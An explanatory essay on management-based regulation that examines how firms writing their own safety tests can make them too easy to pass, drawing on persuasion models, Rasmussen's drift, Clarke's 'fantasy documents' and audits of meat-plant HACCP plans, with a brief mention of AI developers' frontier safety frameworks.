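# When regulated firms write their own safety tests, what keeps the tests hard

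## How firms come to write their own safety tests

Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse the dangers of its own operations, write a plan for dealing with them and follow that plan, without prescribing the means or the result. Chemical plants, slaughterhouses, pipelines and offshore oil rigs all work under rules of this type. Part of what the firm writes works as a test. The plan lists what could go wrong and sets a measurement that must come out right before work goes ahead, and the firm takes that measurement itself. These tests may be hazard analyses, statistical models or product evaluations. In each case, the firm that must pass the test chooses its scope, method or pass mark.

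Disasters prompted several of these rules. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), the article that named the approach, traces the American chemical rules to the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, adopted its rule in 1992. According to *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Transportation Research Board, 2018), a US National Academies committee report, the offshore drilling regulator proposed a similar rule for oil rigs in 2006 and finalised it in October 2010, about six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico.

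### One factory under three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's activity into three stages (planning, acting and output) and classify rules by the stage at which the state intervenes.

A regulator who steps in at the acting stage tells the firm which measures to take. For example, a factory must fit its chimney with a scrubber, a device that takes sulphur out of smoke, or put a particular type of valve on a tank and inspect the valve every six months. Managers know exactly what to do, and an inspector can see whether they have done it. But the regulator has to know that the valve suits the tank, and a factory whose engineers find something better must still buy the valve.

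Prescribing the result avoids that problem. The regulator caps the sulphur that leaves the chimney, and the factory may burn cleaner coal, install a scrubber or get more energy out of each tonne. The cap works because an instrument in the chimney can measure sulphur. The state wants the tank never to burst, but no instrument can measure that, and a tank that will burst in its twelfth year has the same record for the first eleven as one that never will.

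The remaining option is a rule for the planning stage, which requires the factory's engineers to work out how the tank, its pipes and its operators could fail and decide which failures matter most. They must then choose safeguards, write operating procedures, train the staff and repeat the process periodically. The regulator sets the plan's headings, and the firm writes the content.

Regulators often call such rules "performance-based", because firms keep their freedom over equipment. The rules do not demand a certain level of safety, though many members of the Transportation Research Board committee that studied them began with the impression that they did. To clear up the confusion, the committee drew up a grid. It separates rules that prescribe means from rules that prescribe ends, and rules aimed at one cause of harm ("micro") from rules aimed at the whole problem ("macro"). The valve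 is micro-means and the sulphur cap is micro-ends. A planning rule is macro-means, because it prescribes an activity, management, rather than a safety result. The factory with the tank can therefore follow every step of a planning rule and remain dangerous if its plan is poor. Macro-ends covers liability and general duties, such as a penalty for any spill, but managers may discount an accident they do not expect, and a bankrupt firm cannot pay.

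### When the state leaves the planning to the firm

If regulators could gather information and enforce rules at no cost, any of the three approaches would do. Since they cannot, Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends on cost. Prescribing the means costs little where firms are similar and their technology changes slowly, because one good answer fits them all. Prescribing results costs little where the state can measure the harm, or something closely tied to it. The case for a planning rule is strongest where firms differ widely, from one another or from year to year, and the state cannot readily observe results.

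Food meets both conditions. Federal meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff", which cannot detect microbes. Laboratory tests can, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back, and contamination varies even within one batch. Firms also differ. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most foods other than meat, noted that even among fruit juice processors, no two share the same supplies, technique or facilities.

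Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, make the same case by looking at how firms are managed. Older rules treated a factory as a "black box", although its managers know best how to change it, and two firms in the same trade can have very different environmental records depending on their management. But Coglianese and Nash doubt that environmental protection should rely mainly on planning rules, because they expect the gains to be too small and too unreliable.

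Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that if the state knows too little about a factory to choose its valves or measure its safety, it may well know too little to tell a good plan from a bad one. The dangers that only a firm's own experts can find are also the easiest for the firm to leave out of its plan.

They argue that a law that only compels firms to act on what they find discourages them from looking. Suppose the factory's managers think that a study has a 10% chance of turning up a change worth $1 million to the firm. The expected gain is $100,000, so they will commission the study if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study turns up a change that helps only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to make it at a cost of $2 million. The expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the managers do better by not commissioning the study. The food and chemical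 rules require firms both to plan and to carry out their plans. Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not require them to carry out the plan. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects anyway, and there is evidence that planning rules can reduce pollution, at least for a time.

A Transportation Research Board committee that studied pipelines and offshore oil in four countries concluded that the choice of regulatory design depends on the problem, the industry and the regulator's own abilities. It declined to rank the designs and thought a mixture often works best. External corrosion of steel pipe is well understood, so American and Canadian regulators order operators to install an established form of electrical protection. Damage from digging depends on what surrounds the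 pipe, so the American regulator requires both a call-before-you-dig system and a damage-prevention programme that each operator writes for itself. Large pipeline companies tend to like rules that require them to make their own plans, while small gas utilities, which are short of engineers, often prefer to be told what to do.

The regulator's staff may be the tightest constraint. Britain and Norway phased out checklist inspectors for offshore oil in favour of engineers who can argue with a company about its plan. The American pipeline regulator depends on state inspectors for local gas networks and gives them an 11-page form with about 50 mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the written procedures contain a method for ranking threats. Its own auditors use a 132-page manual for the large transmission lines and are supposed to judge the content of the programme. State inspectors can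 use the short form to check that a plan has the right sections, but it helps them much less in judging whether the plan is any good.

### The parts of a test

A self-written test, such as the one for the factory's tank, has six parts. The engineers first list the hazards, which might include corrosion, overfilling and a lorry hitting the outlet pipe. They give each hazard a danger rating, usually by judging how likely it is and how much harm it would do. They then set a pass mark, for example that an operator must have ten minutes between the high-level alarm and an overflow. During execution, somebody times the operators and records the result. During review, someone else, such as a colleague, an auditor or a government inspector, examines the work. The engineers revise the test when the plant changes or when they learn something new from an accident elsewhere.

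A weakness in any one part can make the others ineffective. Ten minutes may be a demanding pass mark, but it doesn't address corrosion if corrosion isn't on the list, and a low danger rating can exempt the factory from setting a pass mark at all.

Rules differ in how many of these parts the firm controls. At the time of Coglianese and Lazer's study, American food plants chose their own limits and schedule of checks, and the official guides were not binding. The plants could start work under the plan without anyone's approval, whereas Canadian fish processors needed approval in advance.

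Most of the evidence on how well such tests work comes from four industries. An American chemical plant that holds more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances must do a process hazard analysis, its own study of how the process could fail and what would stop an accident. It must then write operating procedures based on that study and arrange an audit of its compliance every three years.

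Food plants write their own safety plans under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. Each plant picks its critical control points, which are the production steps where it must stay within a measured limit, such as a cooking temperature. The plant must also record that it stayed within each limit.

With their supervisors' permission, large banks may use their own statistical models to estimate how much money they could lose. The estimate helps determine how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) the bank must hold.

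Developers of the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which state the severe risks they test for and what they will do about the results. The first frameworks were voluntary, but California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow the ones they publish.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) supports the extension to AI. It argues that fixed barriers, like roadside guardrails, are unrealistic for AI and that management-based regulation, a flexible "leash", will work better. AI is too heterogeneous for prescriptive rules, according to *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), the Society for Risk Analysis' press release on the article. This is the first of the two conditions from 2003. Coglianese and Crum add that a leash protects people only while a human keeps a firm grip on the handle.

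The industries differ in how soon anyone learns that a test was wrong. A bank can compare its model with its trading losses every day, and a laboratory can check a meat sample within days. But a chemical plant with a bad hazard analysis may run for decades without an accident.

### Hard tests and false passes

A hard test passes few unsafe plants. The false pass rate measures this as the share of unsafe plants, products or models that the test would pass. If 20 plants are unsafe, a test with a false pass rate of 10% passes 2 of them, and a test with a rate of 50% passes 10.

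Suppose both tests also pass all 80 safe plants. The hard test then passes 82 plants, 1 in 41 of them unsafe, and the easy test passes 90, 1 in 9 of them unsafe. To an outsider, the two totals look much the same.

A low false pass rate is useful only if safe plants can still pass, since a test that fails every plant has a false pass rate of zero. The rate also has to cover the dangers that matter. A study of the factory's tank might identify every slippery ladder but miss an overflow that could poison the neighbourhood.

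Measuring the rate is much harder than defining it, because measurement requires an independent way to tell which plants are unsafe, and planning rules exist largely where the state lacks one. Investigators instead use a second opinion from outside experts, a laboratory sample or the accident record. The accident record is a poor substitute when disasters are rare. The Transportation Research Board committee points out that a useless regime can look effective after a long period without accidents, and that a sound one can be discredited by a single catastrophe.

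### Easy from the start, drifted, or ignorant

Suppose an investigator finds that the factory's current hazard analysis leaves out overfilling. The managers may have omitted it from the first version because an automatic shut-off is expensive, in which case the test was easy from the start. Or a later revision may have dropped it, which would be drift, a change over time that makes a test easier to pass, whether or not anybody intended it. Or the test may be poor because nobody at the factory knew that the level gauge sticks in cold weather.

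The false pass rate could be the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Training and shared accident reports are the remedy for ignorance. They will not help much if managers already know about the gauge, and having somebody else set part of the test is more promising in that case. A check on revisions is the useful safeguard against drift.

A single error in a firm's safety test usually isn't enough to show whether the firm made it through ignorance or by choice. Honest mistakes should make some limits too strict and others too lax, and should affect hazards that are cheap to fix as often as those that are expensive to fix. If the omissions are mostly hazards that are expensive to fix, ignorance becomes a less convincing explanation.

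Drift can also happen without any edits. If the factory doubles the speed at which it fills the tank but leaves the alarm where it was, the plant still passes under the old study, even though it is now more dangerous. Routine can have a similar effect. The committee warns that planning may become a "paperwork exercise" for some firms, and people in the offshore industry call thick documentation with little relation to practice "pencil-whipping".

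A single audit cannot show drift, because drift is a change over time. An auditor who finds that a test passes half of all unsafe plants has learned only that the test is easy today. The rate may have been 50% from the beginning, risen from 10%, or fallen from 80% as the firm improved. For example, Coglianese and Lazer report that three years after the FDA's HACCP rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply. This is good evidence that the plans were defective, but it does not show whether they were getting worse.

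Even two audits settle the matter only if they apply the same standard, since auditors who have learned more by the second audit will find more faults in an unchanged plan. Counting passes doesn't solve this problem. If the number of plants that pass rises from 82 to 90 out of 100, the share of unsafe plants that pass may have risen from 10% to 50% with 20 plants still unsafe, or it may have stayed at 10% while the number of unsafe plants fell to about 11. To find out which happened, someone has to go back to the plants and to earlier versions of their plans. In 2002, officials at the two largest federal meat inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years just to review all the plans in their areas, so a second review of any plan to compare with the first was a long way off.

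## What a firm gains from an easy test

A firm can benefit from designing its own safety test, even though readers know it wants to pass and can discount a pass accordingly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this is possible even if the reader reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the test works and why the firm chose it.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Of the defendants, 30% are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must by law report whatever the investigation finds, but decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven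 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, and the judge convicts all 60 despite knowing all this.

### The firm's best test

The same reasoning applies to a firm and a regulator. Suppose that 60 of every 100 systems are safe, but neither side knows which. The regulator approves a system only if passing the test means it is at least 90% likely to be safe. Without a test, the regulator approves nothing. With a perfect test, it approves the 60 safe systems.

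The firm can do better than that. It has no reason to fail a safe system, so its test passes all 60. It can also pass some unsafe systems, as long as at least 90% of the systems that pass are safe, because the regulator will still trust a pass. Since 60 is 90% of 66⅔, the limit is 6⅔ unsafe systems. The firm's best test therefore passes one in six of the 40 unsafe systems and gets the firm about 67 approvals.

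If the regulator accepts 75% confidence, the firm can pass 20 of the 40 unsafe systems. If 60% is enough, the regulator would approve an untested system, so the firm can use a test that passes everything. In general, if a share *s* of systems is safe and the regulator requires confidence *c*, the firm's test can have a false pass rate as high as *s*(1 − *c*) / ((1 − *s*)*c*), up to a limit of 100%.

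| Confidence the regulator requires | False pass rate of the firm's best test | Approvals per 100 systems | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.5% | 61 | fewer than 1 |
| 90% | 17% | 67 | 7 |
| 75% | 50% | 80 | 20 |
| 60% | 100% | 100 | 40 |

The false pass rate here depends on what the regulator demands. The firm is equally honest, and equally self-interested, in every row.

The regulator gains nothing from the 90% test. A regulator who sets the threshold at 90% must think one unsafe approval is as bad as nine safe approvals are good. The 60 safe approvals and 6⅔ unsafe ones therefore cancel out, and the regulator would have done as well to reject all 100 systems. A regulator who could promise in advance to approve only after a perfect test would do much better, because the firm would rather run that test and get 60 approvals than get none. But the promise is hard to keep,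 because once the firm presents a pass on the one-in-six test, a regulator who looks only at the case at hand has no reason to refuse.

The formula also lets a test get easier over time without the regulator relaxing anything. If the industry improves until 80 systems in 100 are safe, a pass can still give 90% confidence that a system is safe when the test lets through 44% of the unsafe ones, up from 17%. The number of unsafe systems approved then rises from about 7 to about 9 of every 100 tested.

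### Readers who cannot see the test

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start with the same beliefs, that the firm can build any test it likes, and that it cares only about approval. They also assume that the firm publicly commits to a design and cannot hide or alter the result. Drug trials come close to this. A company must submit a trial's design to the FDA before it gathers any data, and a departure from the design invalidates the study.

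Most self-written tests fit the model less well, mainly because the regulator may not know what share of unsafe systems the test passes. Coglianese and Lazer doubted that a regulator who knows little about a factory could tell a good plan from a bad one. Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020), in *Regulating Agencies*, likewise conclude that planning rules work best when the regulator can evaluate the plans. Suppose the regulator believes that the test passes one in six unsafe systems when it really passes half. The regulator then approves 80 systems, believing that each is 90% likely to be safe, when the true figure is 75%.

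Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that if the reader is fully rational, the firm cannot gain more on average by communicating in any other way, including concealment, than it can in their model. Any further gain comes from readers who misjudge the test.

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) drops the assumption that everyone can see the test. In its model, a seller privately picks a test, sees the result and decides whether to publish it. If the seller publishes nothing, buyers cannot tell whether it failed or has no usable result, so they offer a middling price.

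The option to hide results changes which test a seller wants. Suppose buyers expect everyone to use test A. A seller who secretly switches to test B, under which the hidden results are worse news, still receives the price buyers pay to silent users of A when it publishes nothing, and earns more when it publishes. Buyers foresee the switch and offer silent sellers less. This continues until sellers use the test under which buyers value a silent seller least. The pass mark then equals that value, because anything worth more is worth certifying.

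The seller's preferred pass mark can be very low. In the paper's worked example, a product has a 50% chance of being good, and a noisy test gives no result 2% of the time. The seller prefers a mark at which every product with more than a 19.4% chance of being good gets a certificate, including many that the test has shown are probably bad. About 88% of products then get a certificate, and a certified product has only a 54% chance of being good.

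DeMarzo and colleagues call such tests "too easy to pass". Products that barely pass are closer in value to the typical failure than to the typical pass, so buyers would learn more from a certificate if those products failed. The most informative pass mark is halfway between the average value of the products that pass and the average value of the rest. A regulator can set this mark as the minimum standard, and sellers will then choose exactly that minimum.

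In the paper's model, sellers prefer accurate and reliable tests to sloppy ones, because good results then carry more weight. Sellers who privately know that their product is good may also pick a harder test to set themselves apart. The model describes a market in which a slightly better result earns a slightly better price, which is not the case with a regulator who can only approve or refuse. Both papers show mathematically that an easy test can be a firm's best choice, but they do not establish how often firms choose one.

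### The price of being caught

Nobody punishes the firm in either model. Once there is a penalty, an easy test pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty.

A firm gains whatever it saves or earns by using an easy test instead of a hard one. Suppose an automatic shut-off for the factory's tank costs $2 million, and the managers can avoid buying it by leaving overfilling out of the hazard analysis. If inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing, the penalty must exceed $40 million to make the omission unprofitable. If the chance rises to 10%, the threshold falls to $20 million. The same arithmetic applies to the fines in laws on AI developers, so their effect depends on the chance of detection as well as their size.

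For a self-written test, the right-hand side can be close to zero even with good inspectors. Where the law lets the firm choose its own pass mark, setting it too low may not be an offence, even if an inspector finds that the plan is poor. The firm's own losses in an accident also belong on this side, but managers who do not expect an accident give them little weight.

Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) offers some evidence from American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had promised to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, as the inequality predicts. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. An earlier paper by the same two researchers found a similar divide in a self-policing programme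 run by the Environmental Protection Agency. Abnormal toxic releases fell on average at facilities that joined, and regulators scrutinised those facilities less, according to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). The researchers found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, but none among those with more problematic records.

One result fits the inequality poorly. Short and Toffel found that facilities followed through better when they had adopted self-regulation without an explicit threat of sanctions. They take this as a sign that some firms comply because they think they should, and that a threat can weaken that motive. They conclude that self-regulation can draw on such motives but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. These facilities were promising to police their own compliance, which is not quite the same as writing the test,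 so the findings apply to pass marks only indirectly.

### Sliding toward the edge

A test can also become easy without anyone calculating a gain. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) drew on decades of research at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark into industrial accidents. He described a workplace as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the firm goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the staff have more work than they will accept; and beyond the third, the operation is unsafe.

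People inside this space constantly try small changes in how they work. Management pushes them away from bankruptcy by asking for lower costs, and they move away from overwork on their own by finding easier ways to do the job. The individual changes may look random, but both pressures move people, on average, toward the third edge, which is an accident.

Backup protections make the movement harder to notice. Suppose the tank has a level gauge, an alarm and an automatic shut-off. The maintenance crew postpones calibrating the gauge because the alarm would catch an overflow. The operators raise the alarm level a little because it keeps interrupting them and the shut-off is there anyway. The purchasing department buys a cheaper shut-off because the gauge and alarm act before it does. Nothing goes wrong after any of these decisions, so nobody learns that they were dangerous together, and the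 hazard analysis on file is still based on three working protections.

Rasmussen found this pattern in court reports on several disasters, including the chemical accidents at Bhopal and Flixborough and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. His most detailed case is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment to the ship, lorries were overloaded, and managers had transferred the ship to a port where the berth required a different docking procedure. People in separate departments had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see the whole situation.

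He expected extra safety margins to disappear as people adapted to them, and safety campaigns to work only while somebody kept them up. He put more hope in showing workers where the limit of safe work lies and letting them practise near it.

Rasmussen describes drift, whereas the persuasion models describe a test that is easy from the start. His evidence has a serious gap because he worked backwards from disasters. Firms that cut the same corners for years without an accident, or that noticed and pulled back, do not appear in court reports, so we cannot estimate the rate of drift from his cases. A broken rule is also weak evidence of drift. Rasmussen himself observed that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, so investigators will find a violation after almost any accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces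 the drift, which supports the logic of his account but adds no measurements from real workplaces.

### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans that were unrealistic from the start. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, the company through which seven oil firms ran the Alaska pipeline, was responsible for the first response and had a 248-page plan for spills in those waters. Clarke examined the plan's assumptions in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989).

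Alyeska included a scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons in the plan only because state regulators insisted. The scenario assumed low waves, good visibility, a five-knot wind, flawless communication and perfect coordination among agencies. Half of the oil would be recovered at sea, and only about 5% would remain in the environment. The scenario for a spill one-fiftieth the size assumed a stronger wind. On the day of the accident, there were 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant on hand, but an effective response would have required nearly 500,000. The barge that carried the floating barriers was unloaded and awaiting replacement, which caused a ten-hour delay. By the third day, the wind had reached 70 miles per hour.

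Clarke came to call such plans "fantasy documents". They promise more than anyone can deliver, and they reassure both the public and the organisation that somebody is in control. His book *Mission Improbable* extends the idea to plans for nuclear meltdowns and nuclear war. Clarke and Perrow applied similar reasoning to the Shoreham nuclear power station, whose planners had little or no relevant experience.

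In a later essay, *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke explains that the Alaskan planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them with little change to a huge spill. Government officials approved the plan. Clarke thinks that officials and oil companies "may well believe in" their own promises. In the 1989 report he describes a habit of filtering out bad news and dwelling on the good, in this case 12 years without a catastrophe.

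Clarke rejects greed as an adequate explanation because the Coast Guard and the state regulators were just as complacent as the oil companies. The regulators' complacency explains why the plan survived review, but not why Alyeska's planners chose the cheaper assumption every time. They could have sincerely believed those assumptions and still found them convenient.

The scenario itself appears to have been easy from the start. There was also drift in Alyeska's ability to carry out the plan. It had once employed a team solely for oil spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the response team other primary duties. Clarke's cases have the same weakness as Rasmussen's, because sociologists mostly study plans that have failed or look absurd. The cases show that firms and regulators can agree on a worthless plan, but they give little evidence of how common such plans are.

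### When having a procedure is enough

Research on American employment law describes how the readers of a test can become less demanding. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but were vague about what employers had to do. Employers responded with grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and equal opportunity offices, which spread from firm to firm. Sociologists call these measures symbolic compliance when they signal attention to the law but do little to achieve its purpose. For example, an equal opportunity office may have no authority to change how managers hire.

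Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied a representative sample of federal discrimination rulings from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in *When organizations rule* (2011). Over time, judges grew more likely to treat an employer's procedures as relevant, and more likely to infer from their mere existence that the employer had not discriminated. Judges deferred to these procedures most readily in cases that depended on the employer's intent, which nobody can observe directly. The state likewise uses planning rules where it cannot easily measure safety.

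Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) studied the same rulings in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* and found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on a procedure without asking whether it worked. The effect was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so hostility to the employees' claims probably does not explain it. A judge who accepts a procedure merely because it exists is like a regulator in the persuasion model who has let the required confidence fall.

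The statistics may have another explanation. Judges write their opinions after making up their minds, and a judge who already favours the employer may mention a grievance procedure to support the decision. Some of the employers who won may also have had procedures that worked. The data cannot show how many rulings were wrong, and the cases concern workplace discrimination rather than physical hazards.

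Not all such procedures are empty. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that agreements holding employers accountable for concrete goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's theory, identifies the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective as a question for future research.

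### Telling self-interest from error

An investigator who finds a lax test usually cannot tell what its writers were thinking, but the pattern of mistakes is easier to examine.

If ten mistakes are honest and independent, and each is as likely to make the test too strict as too lax, the chance that all ten favour the firm is 1 in 1,024. Alyeska's plan had such a run, but its assumptions were not independent, since one optimistic planner could have produced them all. Uneven correction can also leave a test with one-sided mistakes. Suppose engineers make ten errors that are too strict and ten that are too lax. The strict ones stop production, so managers find and fix eight of them, but the lax ones cause no trouble and managers fix only two. The finished test contains two strict errors and eight lax ones, although every error was innocent. A one-sided pattern is therefore good evidence that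 the firm's interests shaped the test, but weaker evidence that anyone intended them to.

Errors that grow with the firm's gain are harder to explain as general optimism. Suppose two factories have the same tank and the same unreliable gauge, but the fix would cost one factory $50,000 and the other $2 million. If hazard analyses leave out the expensive fix much more often than the cheap one, cost is probably the reason. The comparison has to use equally difficult hazards, because expensive problems may also be the ones engineers understand least. Banks' own risk models suit this kind of check, since an investigator can calculate how much capital each bank saves with a low estimate.

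A change to the pass mark can be even more telling when it follows a failed trial. Suppose the factory's plan requires that operators have at least ten minutes to prevent an overflow, a trial shows that they have only eight, and the next version of the plan requires seven. The engineers may have a sound reason, since a failed trial sometimes exposes a badly chosen mark, but they should then be able to show that they look for faults in the test just as hard after a pass. Repeating a failed trial also makes the test easier to pass. If an unsafe plant has a one-in-six chance of passing each trial and the results are independent, three attempts raise its chance of at least one pass to 42%. An outsider can detect either practice only if the firm recorded and dated its pass mark before the first trial and recorded every attempt.

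## Choosing which hazards count: food safety plans

American meat and poultry plants have written their own safety plans since the late 1990s. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the meat inspection agency of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), issued its HACCP rule in July 1996. The largest plants had to comply by January 1998 and the smallest, with fewer than ten employees, by January 2000. Under HACCP, plants do the monitoring that government staff used to do at every stage of production, and inspectors check that they do it. Federal auditors have read samples of the plans several times, so the evidence on which hazards firms list and which they omit is unusually good.

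### From a flowchart to a limit

A plant starts with a flowchart of each process, from receiving to shipping. For every step, the staff list the biological, chemical and physical hazards and decide whether each is "reasonably likely to occur". FSIS published model plans in 1999 to show how this works. The model for fresh pork sausage appears in *Implementation of the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point System* (2000), an audit by the USDA's Office of Inspector General.

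At the grinding step, the model plan lists metal fragments as a reasonably likely hazard, because the plant's records show that grinding sheds metal. The step therefore needs a critical control point, in this case magnets on the production line. The critical limit is that no metal particle may exceed 1/32 of an inch. Maintenance staff check the magnets every two hours, and twice a shift quality staff run a sample containing planted metal past them. If the magnets fail, the plant sets the affected sausage aside, repairs the magnets, runs the sausage through again and records what it did.

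Leftover sausage meat could carry bacteria into a later batch, but the model's entry under "reasonably likely" is "No" because the plant either destroys the leftovers or cooks them. The rest of that row is blank, so the plant sets no limit for this hazard, assigns nobody to check it and keeps no HACCP record of it.

The plant must then validate its plan by assembling evidence that the controls work. The evidence consists of scientific support for each measure, such as a published study of a cooking temperature, and data from the plant's first 90 days under the plan showing that it can meet the conditions in the study. After that, the plant must reassess the plan at least once a year, and sooner if it changes its ingredients, equipment or anything else that could affect the hazards.

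### The "reasonably likely" gate

Everything after the hazard analysis depends on whether the plant judges a hazard reasonably likely to occur. Under the rule, a hazard is reasonably likely if a prudent plant would set up controls for it, for example because it has occurred before. The plant needs at least one critical control point for each hazard it judges reasonably likely, but for any other hazard it only has to keep documents that support its decision.

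Those documents often describe a prerequisite programme, a routine outside the HACCP plan such as a cleaning schedule or a purchasing rule. According to FSIS's *Performance of the Hazard Analysis Verification Task*, the agency's instructions to its inspectors, such a programme may keep a hazard from becoming reasonably likely. The HACCP regulations set no specific requirements for monitoring, corrective action or record-keeping in these programmes. If the plant keeps records to support a hazard decision, it must let inspectors see them.

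A plant's reasoning about hazards can become circular. It may judge a hazard unlikely because a control works, then exempt that control from the plan's strictest checks because the hazard is unlikely.

Some plants buy beef trimmings and grind them into hamburger. The trimmings may carry *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain of gut bacteria that can kill, and grinding spreads it through the batch. Managers at such a plant can write the hazard analysis in one of two ways.

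| | *E. coli* judged reasonably likely | *E. coli* judged not reasonably likely |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The plant tests every lot before grinding | The supplier sends a test certificate with every lot |
| Critical limit | No *E. coli* O157:H7 detected | None |
| What counts as a failure | A positive test | A missing certificate |
| What the plant must do about a bad lot | Follow the corrective action in its plan | Respond to an unforeseen hazard, if anyone discovers it |

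FSIS uses a plant of the second type as an example in its instructions. If an inspector finds the plant grinding a lot that has no certificate, the plant has broken the rules, because it no longer has support for its decision. If the lot has a certificate but the supplier's test missed the bacteria, the plant has no limit of its own that it could have violated.

Suppose one piece in 100 in a contaminated lot carries the bacteria, and the supplier tests 60 pieces. The chance that all 60 are clean is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so more than half of such lots arrive with a valid certificate. A second, independent test of 60 pieces at the grinding plant would cut the false pass rate to about 30%. The managers' answer at the gate determines whether their plan has to include such a test.

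Relying on the supplier can still make sense, because the slaughterhouse can wash or treat a carcass before the bacteria spread, while the grinding plant has no step that kills them. The purchasing rule is weak mainly when nobody checks how well the supplier tests.

### Controls outside the plan

The Inspector General's auditors visited 15 plants in eight states between April and December 1999 and reviewed 57 of the plants' 107 HACCP plans in depth. They found at least one incomplete plan at 14 plants. One plant had written 20 plans, eight of which contained no critical control points because the plant had judged that no significant hazard was likely. Its pork sausage plan had none, although the FSIS model for that type of product had six. The same plant had failed the government's *Salmonella* standard twice before passing on its third attempt.

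Nine plants relied on outside programmes instead of critical control points in their hazard analyses. The auditors counted 149 processing steps at which a plant judged a hazard significant but named a cleaning routine, an operating procedure or government inspection as the control. At another 40 steps, a plant cited an outside programme as its reason for judging the hazard insignificant. One plant justified having no control point for cold storage by citing operating procedures it had not yet written.

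The auditors also found that plants that had adopted HACCP voluntarily before the government required it generally reduced their control points once the rule took effect, often to one per plan. One plant cut its control points from six to one. Another removed metal detection from its list of control points. Both plants continued the checks they had removed from their plans, but FSIS no longer oversaw those checks.

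Inspectors told the auditors they thought plants did this because FSIS monitored only the controls that a plant declared in its plan, so a shorter plan meant less government involvement, fewer grounds for shutting the plant down and less risk that damaging information would become public. This explanation fits the inequality between the gain from an easy test and the expected penalty, since deleting a control point reduced the chance of detection and cost the plant almost nothing. But the auditors did not report that any manager admitted to this motive. A manager might also have wanted a short list so that workers would concentrate on the most important steps.

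The plants therefore moved controls into documents that inspectors checked less, but the sample cannot show how common this was, because the auditors chose the 15 plants by judgement, mixing known problem plants with satisfactory ones. The government's test became easier to pass, since a plant could now neglect five of its six checks without violating its HACCP plan. This did not necessarily make the food more dangerous. Plants monitored many more steps than they declared, and the auditors found no flagrant violations of hygiene standards at any of them.

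The Inspector General recommended minimum control points for each type of process and advance notice of any change to a plan. FSIS refused to approve control points or to require notice of changes. It thought that if inspectors dictated a plan's contents, they would undermine the plant's responsibility for it, and that even reviewing hazard analyses for completeness would amount to approval. The Inspector General replied that an inspector who finds the control points sufficient has in effect approved them, and that if plants didn't have to give notice of changes, a plant could run an inadequate process for a long time before FSIS knew.

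### What inspectors missed

Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), returned to the subject two years later in *Meat and Poultry* (2002), which drew on 47 in-depth reviews that FSIS carried out in 2000 and 2001. The reviewers found significant violations in the plans of 44 plants, and 42 of those plants had an incomplete hazard analysis.

FSIS had picked these plants because they had known problems, so the figures do not describe the whole industry. Thirty-one had failed the *Salmonella* standard twice in a row, and most of the others had tested positive for dangerous bacteria. Yet at 15 of the 47, the hazard analysis did not list the bacterium that had prompted the review as reasonably likely to occur. FSIS reviewers called this omission "egregious" at one plant that did not count *Salmonella* as a likely hazard even though it had failed two sets of *Salmonella* tests.

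Ordinary inspectors had overlooked many of the defects. In three districts where FSIS checked a random sample of plants, inspectors had failed to record basic deficiencies at about 91% of them. Nationwide, 2,776 of 5,057 plants (55%) had no recorded HACCP violation in fiscal year 2001. FSIS officials were surprised, and one said that there are no perfect plants. At 10 of 43 plants where in-depth reviews had found serious problems in carrying out the plan, inspectors had recorded no HACCP violation in the previous 12 months. USDA accepted GAO's recommendations but thought the report gave FSIS too little credit for its progress.

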